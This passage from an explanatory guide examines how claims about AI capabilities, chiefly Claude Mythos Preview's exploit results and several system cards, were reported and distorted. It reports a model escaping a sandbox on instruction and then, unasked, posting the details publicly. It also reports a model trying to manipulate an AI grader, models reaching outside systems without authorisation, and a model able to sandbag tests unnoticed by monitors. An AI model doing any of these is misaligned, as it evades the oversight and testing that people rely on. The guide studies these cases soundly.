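The comparison with Opus 4.6 also changed as people repeated it. The "two times out of several hundred attempts" came from earlier work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Anthropic only later turned that work into a formal test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* nevertheless presented the 2 and the 181 as results of "the same test". The technical post made this mistake easy to make, because it said that Anthropic "re-ran this experiment" for the new model. On the formal test, the rates for any success were 84.0% for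 Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6, a ratio of between five and six to one. The ratio for full success must be larger, because Opus 4.6 so rarely got that far, but 181 to 2 makes it seem more precisely known than it was.

*How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode recorded two days after the launch, simplified the result further. Rob Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug into "something really bad" 1% of the time and Mythos 72% of the time. He left out the missing sandbox and the two bugs. Carlini and colleagues had also written that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser "when directed by a user to do so", and separately that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Wiblin combined these claims into thousands of vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major browser". He opened the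 episode by describing an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth", which Anthropic hadn't claimed.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain the rest were as serious.

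### Evidence from other flaws

Better evidence that the model's skill extended beyond two Firefox bugs came within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks from projects led by university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them with V8's internal sandbox switched on. No other model achieved it on any flaw under the standard set-up, though one did so on two flaws when run with its developer's own software.

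ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and many other programs. With a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15. Despite the low success rate, exploiting 157 different flaws is much stronger evidence of a general skill than 181 successes that mostly used the same two flaws.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks itself, so the testing wasn't fully independent, though ExploitBench's designers verified the results on their benchmark using transcripts from Anthropic. Both benchmarks also use flaws that developers had already patched, so a model could have read about them in training. Carlini and colleagues had seen Mythos Preview refer to published instructions when they gave it some older Linux flaws. A later Anthropic test used Firefox and Windows flaws that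 became public only after the models' training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model could produce working exploits in hours instead of weeks, so memory can't explain the whole result.

### The sandwich in the park

The best-known story in the system card comes from a safety test. Anthropic gave an earlier version of the model a *sandbox* computer, which had tight limits on what it could reach. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and message the researcher in charge. The model got onto the open internet and sent the message, which reached the researcher while he was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape on several public but obscure websites.

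Anthropic called the posting "concerning" but explained in a footnote that the model had not fully escaped. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model, and the model didn't show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported the escape and the posting the next day under the label "Hack + brag", but left out the instruction to escape. It also attributed the episode to Mythos without mentioning that the model was an earlier version. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* went further, saying that the model defied its security limits and then bragged to the researcher by email. But the user had requested the email, and the article's own next paragraph quotes Anthropic's words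 "as requested".

The same article shows how a news story can add a motive to what its source reported. Axios had reported that, in another test, the model tried to manipulate an AI grader after the grader rejected its work. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited Axios for this and called it "an act of revenge", though Axios had not mentioned revenge.

Not every retelling left out the instruction. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* included both the instruction and the early version, and so did Wiblin, whose account of the Firefox test had left out so much. How much detail is lost evidently depends on the claim as well as the speaker. This story is hard to tell properly without saying how it began, whereas a percentage can be stated on its own.

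The model had been told to try to get out, so the episode mainly shows that it could get past a barrier Anthropic had expected to hold. Leaving out that instruction makes it look as if the model wanted to get out. But it would also be wrong to say that the model only did what it was told, because the instruction didn't cover the posting. That was one reckless act by one early version. Anthropic wrote that all the severe incidents of this kind it had seen involved earlier versions, from before some of its most effective safety training.

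Anthropic reported another incident in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), several models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

### What officials did in April

The first known government response came on launch day. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury on Tuesday 7 April. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were invited. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could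 not attend.

Nobody at that meeting could have had much time to read the system card. Anthropic had talked to US officials before the launch, so the officials probably relied on the company's own account. No outside body had yet published a test. None of the flaws in Anthropic's examples was specific to banks, though one example was a browser attack that could let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

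Calling the meeting still seems reasonable. The advice to take precautions would have been just as sensible if the officials had heard 4.4% instead of 72.4%, since a patient attacker needs only one success. The lost qualifications would matter more for a decision that depended on the size of the danger, such as how much capital a bank must hold against cyber attacks.

On Friday, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". According to the system card, the decision was Anthropic's own and did not depend on officials. Both accounts could be true if the company had also made a private promise. The same day, the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks about Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

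The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

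The invented Larch 3 also scored three in ten, so the same wide interval applies here. The average number of steps completed is firmer evidence of progress, because it uses all ten attempts and gives partial credit for near misses.

AISI's test network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that nobody yet knew whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results might also understate the model's ability, since its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing power.

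The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of how good or bad it is at attacking industrial equipment.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the two companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the new models on Thursday 23 April, in separate classified sessions. The public therefore can't compare what the staff heard with the system card. The same report quotes Representative August Pfluger calling what he had just seen at a different briefing "very scary". That briefing covered jailbroken models and showed members how such tools could help somebody plan a school shooting or a bombing. A reader could mistake his quote for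 a reaction to Mythos.

### The case that it was hype

Among the sceptics, Daniel Stenberg had the best first-hand evidence. He is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and his account is in the blog archive headed *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos, but Stenberg's was delayed, so someone else with access scanned curl's code and sent him the report in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

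Stenberg concluded that the hype so far was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more or subtler problems than earlier AI tools, which had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl within a year. He added that curl was a single codebase and that the model might do much better on others. He also said the twenty or so ordinary bugs in the report were very well explained, with hardly any false alarms.

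The curl result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because it came from one initial scan. Carlini and colleagues had run the model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a cost of nearly $20,000, to find their best-known flaw there, which had survived for 27 years. Soon after the curl scan, Stenberg wrote that the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. Most were probably in the code when Mythos Preview examined it. The scan may have missed them because the model was weak or because it was poorly elicited.

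Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and so competes with Anthropic here, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models whose weights anyone can download had "recovered much of the same analysis" of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The dispute that followed was largely about how much help the models had received. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critical reply, explains that AISLE had shown them selected pieces of code, with hints, which is easier than having to search all the code for flaws. With this help, most of the models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one found the flaw in OpenBSD.

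AISLE answered part of this objection with a second test. *System Over Model* reports that small models working through a whole codebase detected the FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked extracts. This is evidence against the idea that only Mythos could have found it. However, neither test required the models to build a working exploit, and AISLE's researchers accepted that doing so might need a model like Mythos.

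This limit was also easy to lose. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers the whole model, but the article leaves open that Mythos may still be ahead in building exploits. Shortening the claim made Mythos sound less capable here, whereas it had exaggerated the model's abilities in the stories about the escape.

A third doubt concerned the model version, the first item in a full restatement. Some commentators pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks. They were often right about the scores, but Mythos Preview had two checkpoints. Several published results came from an early one, and the partners in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one in April. The stronger checkpoint later completed AISI's Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. The early checkpoint's failure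 on Cooling Tower therefore didn't describe the model the partners had.

### Which parts of the claim held

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguished between the two checkpoints. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap a little, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is clearly ahead of the trend.

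Most of these benchmarks measure how well models build exploits, and the Firefox test isn't among them, so the index is a useful check on the launch claim. The check is only partly independent, because some of the scores came from the developers' own tests. Much of the lead came from a few new and difficult benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The best models all scored near the maximum on older benchmarks, so those no longer showed much difference between them. This also helps to explain why GPT-5.5 had seemed level.

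Epoch AI could not reach a similar verdict on finding flaws because no suitable benchmark existed. Instead, it counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could be due to the new model's abilities or to the amount spent on using it. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Nobody has tested this by having an older model search the same code on the same budget.

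The review also relied on the curl scan, but slightly misreported it as finding one real flaw and four false positives, where Stenberg had counted three false positives and one ordinary bug. Epoch AI inferred from the same scan that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a first scan of a project that was about to confirm a record number of flaws. The scan better supports Epoch AI's more modest conclusion that the model's advantage in this area may lie in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws are serious, both of which would help maintainers with limited time.

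Anthropic's claim of a leap in building exploits therefore held up. In July AISI described the April advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen since it began testing. The claim of a leap in finding flaws may also be true, but the evidence so far can't show how much of the result was due to the model and how much to the money spent. The retellings in which Mythos could enter almost any computer, or had rebelled against its makers, went beyond anything Anthropic had tested. The count of 181 exploits was poor support for the conclusion many people drew from it, since it would have been about 11 without two particular bugs. That conclusion was right, but the evidence that established it came mostly from other tests, weeks after the bank chiefs had met.

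## Checking whether a system card supports its own conclusion

Officials who read a system card will usually care less about a count of exploits than about the developer's verdict on whether the model is dangerous. A reader can check that verdict without running a single test, by looking in the card for the answers to four questions:

1. What exactly did the developer conclude about the risk?
2. Which results did it cite for that conclusion?
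3. What rule connects the results to the conclusion?
4. What result would have reversed it?

Suppose the maker of a fictional model, Larch 3, reports three successes in ten attempts and concludes that the model is below the threshold. If the company defined "below the threshold" as fewer than five successes, then five would have reversed the conclusion, and critics can dispute that cutoff. If it gave no rule, it could have stated the same conclusion after nine successes.

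### Three verdicts from spring 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about AI companies' safety practices, used much the same questions to check reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that the models' scores often looked strong to him, and that the companies usually didn't explain why such scores meant the models were safe.

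His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI rates a model as a "High" biological risk if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, which placed o3 just below the threshold. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 scored so high on one that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point where scores are too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three.

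A possible defence of OpenAI's verdict is that matching an expert's knowledge is different from getting a novice through weeks of laboratory work, since a novice can ruin an experiment even with perfect instructions. The four scores therefore don't show whether o3 was over or under the threshold, and on this defence even perfect scores would have left the verdict unchanged. OpenAI must have relied on other evidence, such as a study of novices or the judgement of its experts, but Stein-Perlman found no explanation of it in the card.

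The other two companies' biology verdicts had similar gaps.

| Model | Verdict | Results reported | Rule | What would have reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | On the cusp of helping novices, but not there yet | Four tests, three of them at or above expert level | None given | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Does not "consistently or completely" help with the key difficult stages | Six multiple-choice tests; open-ended attempts mentioned without results | None given | Not stated |
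| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level that requires stricter safeguards | Many tests, often with a threshold for each | Mostly unexplained, with no account of which tests decided the matter | Not stated |

The cyber chapters were missing different steps. OpenAI said a dangerous model would "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, but it never defined what would be sufficient, even though its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an older model on three simulated networks but gave no score, although the older model had already passed two of the three.

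Stein-Perlman's complaint is about the reports, and the verdicts could still be correct. He acknowledged that the companies might have good unpublished reasons for some of their choices. None of the three companies seems to have answered him publicly.

### When the tester doesn't try hard enough

Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation. He admitted that he hand-picked his examples, because companies publish too little for anyone to check this systematically.

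One example is a set of AI research tasks on which Anthropic tested two of its own models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. But METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. This is the closest thing to a company reply on this point. It may be a good reason, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap it explains.

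In a more extreme case, Meta concluded from low scores that its models were not much help to hackers. When other researchers repeated the tests and let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests couldn't support it.

The way attempts are counted can also change a score substantially. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72. (If 0.15 were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to produce that increase.) Stein-Perlman preferred the second method because real users can try again and keep the best answer. That argument is good for computer code, which people can run to see if it works, but weaker for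 biology, where a novice with eight protocols may have no way of telling which one is right.

Testers now seem to put in more effort. OpenAI explained in *GPT-5.6 August Updates* that it tests dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The method is sensible, but the result is not necessarily an upper bound, because better tools or prompts might still raise the score. OpenAI had earlier described such results as a lower bound, which is the safer reading.

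### Scores for the reports themselves

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked the same generation of reports more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The researchers judged whether each report satisfied, partly satisfied or didn't satisfy each criterion.

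| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test (ProtocolQA), 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

A report combining the best practice from all three would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full. None of the three met the other seven, even in part. Reed and colleagues considered the most notable gaps to be example questions, full details of elicitation, and what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The last of these is the fourth question above, so a separate team using a formal checklist found the same gap as Stein-Perlman.

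All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. To limit their bias, the researchers mostly scored each test independently and settled disagreements as a group. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for objections. They judged only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks, and only in three reports.

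Their case studies show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a virology test that asks for one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59%, which suggests that they were equally good at virology. The test's designers later tried both models in a harder format that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI couldn't have followed the designers' recommendation, which came out after its card, but a note on the likely effect of the format would have warned readers.

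Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. These results look much more worrying than a modest improvement over the last Gemini. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison was also flawed, because the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model.

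### Late and missing cards

These three reports were among the most detailed available, but one of them came late. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a safety report, and that critics said the company had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Reed and colleagues date the version they scored to 27 June, about three months after the launch. In the meantime, people could use the model and quote Google's claims about its strengths, but they had much less information about its dangers.

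Other developers published a report but left out dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compared seven companies, found no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how well they explained the circumstances of the testing. R1's report scored 0.22 out of 2, tied with a Mistral report for the lowest score.

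A missing test is not evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. "The developer reported no biological risk" could mean that the developer tested for it and found none, or that it never tested, and anyone who repeats the sentence should find out which.

A reader who can't find a system card may find it under another name or inside another document. Google DeepMind puts the full results in separate safety reports and only a summary in its model cards. OpenAI covered two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix it added to an existing card nearly three weeks after that card came out. Cards also change after publication, so a quotation from one should come with the date the card was read. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a correction to health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted.

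### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer's failure to show that its model is safe doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Most of the tests, like the troubleshooting test in McCaslin and colleagues' sample entry, are easier than the real task. If a model fails one, that is much stronger evidence that it can't do the real task than a pass would be that it can.

Suppose, for example, that testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would pass their test 95% of the time, but a model without it would still pass 70% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 20% to 4%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 25%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model has the ability, but it leaves the testers without the stronger reassurance that a failure would have given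 them.

As models improve, they pass one easy test for dangerous capabilities after another, until the developer has no test left that can rule the danger out. The developer can then look for harder tests, release the model anyway, or add safeguards as though the danger were proven. If it adds safeguards on that basis, the model's rating looks the same in a summary table as one based on proof.

| Position | What the developer has | Usual wording |
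|---|---|---|
| Not shown safe | Tests that can't exclude the ability | "Cannot rule out" |
| Treated as dangerous by precaution | The same tests, and a decision to add safeguards | "Treat as", "treating as" |
| Shown dangerous | Tests in which the model displayed the ability | "Has", "meets the threshold" |

Two decisions in 2025 were precautionary. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. In July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, a "High" rating for biology. OpenAI also called its decision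 precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

The headline "AI can now help build bioweapons" would overstate both decisions by presenting a choice about safeguards as a finding about the model. "Companies admit they have no proof" would be accurate but would probably leave readers less worried than the evidence warranted. Stein-Perlman was brief and fair when he wrote that, according to Anthropic, Opus 4 "might have dangerous capabilities".

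In April 2025 OpenAI placed o3 below the threshold despite its expert-level scores. A month later, Anthropic was unsure whether its own model was above the threshold and acted as if it were. The evidence may have differed less than the burden of proof. OpenAI seems to have asked whether its tests showed the danger, while Anthropic asked whether its tests ruled it out. By July OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's approach, at least for ChatGPT Agent.

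In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. Some press coverage kept this qualification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) included "cannot rule out" in its opening sentence and "potential" in its headline. On 3 September, OpenAI published the system card for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and wrote that the model "meets our Critical threshold".

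A reporter who wrote in August that Astra had reached the Critical level would have overstated OpenAI's claim at the time, even though OpenAI said the same thing a few weeks later. A reporter who still wrote "cannot rule out" in October would have understated the company's updated claim.

OpenAI also published the rule behind its Astra verdict before the release. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI used slightly looser wording in the summary at the front of the card. It wrote that Astra can do such work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of the steps, and it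 dropped the reference to every severity. This is probably plainer language for a general reader, but an official who needs to know which condition Astra met, and how fully, should work from the longer version.

Wording alone can't settle which position a developer is in, since "treat as" may be a cautious habit. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in both cyber and biology. Anthropic's wording changed over the same summer. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its first level of chemical and biological danger. In September, it judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, has them, meaning that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

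### A card from November 2026

Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, together with Claude Fable 5.2, the same model under tighter safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, quotes the main biology results. Those results are enough to try the four questions on.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its second biological and chemical threshold. The September card had described a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

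The results came largely from exercises in which people worked with the model, and they were mixed. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

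A reader can infer the rule from this. An expert designing a new weapon has to know which ideas are new and which would work, and the model was bad at both. The verdict therefore follows from the results, unlike o3's verdict in 2025. However, the teams had serious operational problems, which Anthropic thought were not necessarily the model's fault, so the model might have done better with better software around it.

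The fourth question still has no answer. The estimate of working days nearly doubled but the verdict stayed the same, so either that figure doesn't count towards CB-2 or the trigger is above 15 days. It is also unclear whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision, but he asked what higher number would have changed it and complained that such marginal judgements are "ultimately a function of vibes". He also doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance.

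The rule may change between cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its changes. Anyone comparing "not CB-2" in June with "not CB-2" in November should first check that CB-2 meant the same thing both times. An update may well be an improvement, but Feynman found that a series of reasonable-sounding changes to NASA's criteria had kept the shuttle flying.

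Practice has improved since spring 2025 on the second and third questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also from November, has separate sections for the tests used to assess each biological threshold and for tests that are only informational, so readers can tell which results were meant to count. This helps when a card includes a striking test such as Bio-Probe. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this test, in which the model has to predict whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI calls it exploratory, and it uses only 21 experimental results from seven academics, so a good score would attract more attention than it deserves as evidence.

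Anthropic has also become more open about its doubts. In June it called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and in September it held its view "with some uncertainty". But these are isolated examples, and a fair comparison would require scoring the 2026 cards against STREAM, as Reed and colleagues did for the 2025 cards.

A low score can rule out a danger only if the model was trying, and recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to do so, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was in a test, and its results on some of the biology tests slipped slightly. Mowshowitz worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model might have been holding back. There is no direct evidence that it was, and a small drop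 could easily be chance. But testers used to be able to fix weak elicitation with better tools and more attempts, and these won't help much if a model deliberately underperforms.

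## Comparing a launch announcement with later independent tests

Some faults in a claim show up only when somebody repeats the test or traces where a number came from, so even a careful reader of a system card will miss them. Later evidence is now available for four OpenAI announcements made between 2019 and 2025. The models are out of date, so the cases help readers learn what to check but don't show what AI can do today.

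### GPT-2: how dangerous, and how sure?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for a page or more, but released only a version about 8% of the full model's size. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed this decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain some time for discussion.

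The next day, the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) said that the software was "too dangerous to make public". The article's second sentence reported that the creators were worried about misuse. TechRadar ran a similar headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, but the article said only that the system "could be dangerous in the wrong hands". The Next Web complained that most of the reporting was quite deep but the headlines were not.

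Those headlines presented OpenAI's worry as a settled conclusion and left out its doubt about its own decision. They also made the model sound more reliable than it was. OpenAI had hand-picked its published samples, and estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Cockburn, however, included the 50% figure and added that the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, reportedly took ten attempts.

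In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and study the effects of each. In August it reported a study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 articles. By November, when OpenAI released the full model, researchers had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version half its size (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

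The lack of misuse can't show what an immediate release would have done, because the public didn't have the full model for most of those nine months. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size copy.

Misuse did come later, with stronger models. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not worried about much, such as spam for dubious medical products. The misuse it had feared most also occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed think tank. Most of the posts got few views, and the think tank's articles were largely copied from real academics without the use of ChatGPT.

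OpenAI's account of its motives has also changed. *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) presents GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and traces that caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this explanation, saying that "none of it" had rested on such a belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, since it discusses fake news and spam at length and never mentions sudden jumps, though OpenAI may have had motives it didn't state.

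Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still said OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks. OpenAI was concerned about misuse and unsure whether it was right to hold the model back. Anyone repeating that a company called its model dangerous should check what the company said and how firmly it said it.

### GPT-4: better than whom?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Four researchers, including the law professor Daniel Katz, ran the test, and Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* reports that their results came out as part of the launch. Tech Brew (2024) attributes the percentile to OpenAI's technical report and the score of 297 out of 400 to the researchers' separate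 paper.

The paper said little about percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) points out that a footnote described the score as "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. OpenAI put the percentile in the first paragraph of its research page. Its technical report gave sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for the bar exam, and described its estimates as conservative.

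The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The best-known unofficial chart that fits the claim comes from the Illinois exam of February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The middle candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July, so the same score earns a much higher percentile in February. Martínez compared OpenAI's reported score of 298 with the scores of different groups.

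| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The drop from 62nd to 45th is easy to reproduce. GPT-4 beat about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, but about 31 of those 100 scored below 270, the usual pass mark. Without them, it beat 31 of the remaining 69, which is 45%. (Martínez's abstract says 48th, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

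His estimates also have weaknesses. The July figures come from an Illinois exam that was similar but not identical to the national one. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

Still, few readers of "top 10% of test takers" would have pictured people retaking an exam they had failed. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who pass if the question is how GPT-4 compares with a lawyer. He also mentions a drawback of the second comparison, which is that lawyers gain little from scoring far above the pass mark, so a high score is poor evidence that one lawyer is better than another.

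The essay results are the least certain. The graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide, and they reported no training as bar examiners. If they were nine points too generous, the essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. Only a very large grading error would have turned GPT-4's pass into a fail, because it scored 28 points above the usual passing mark.

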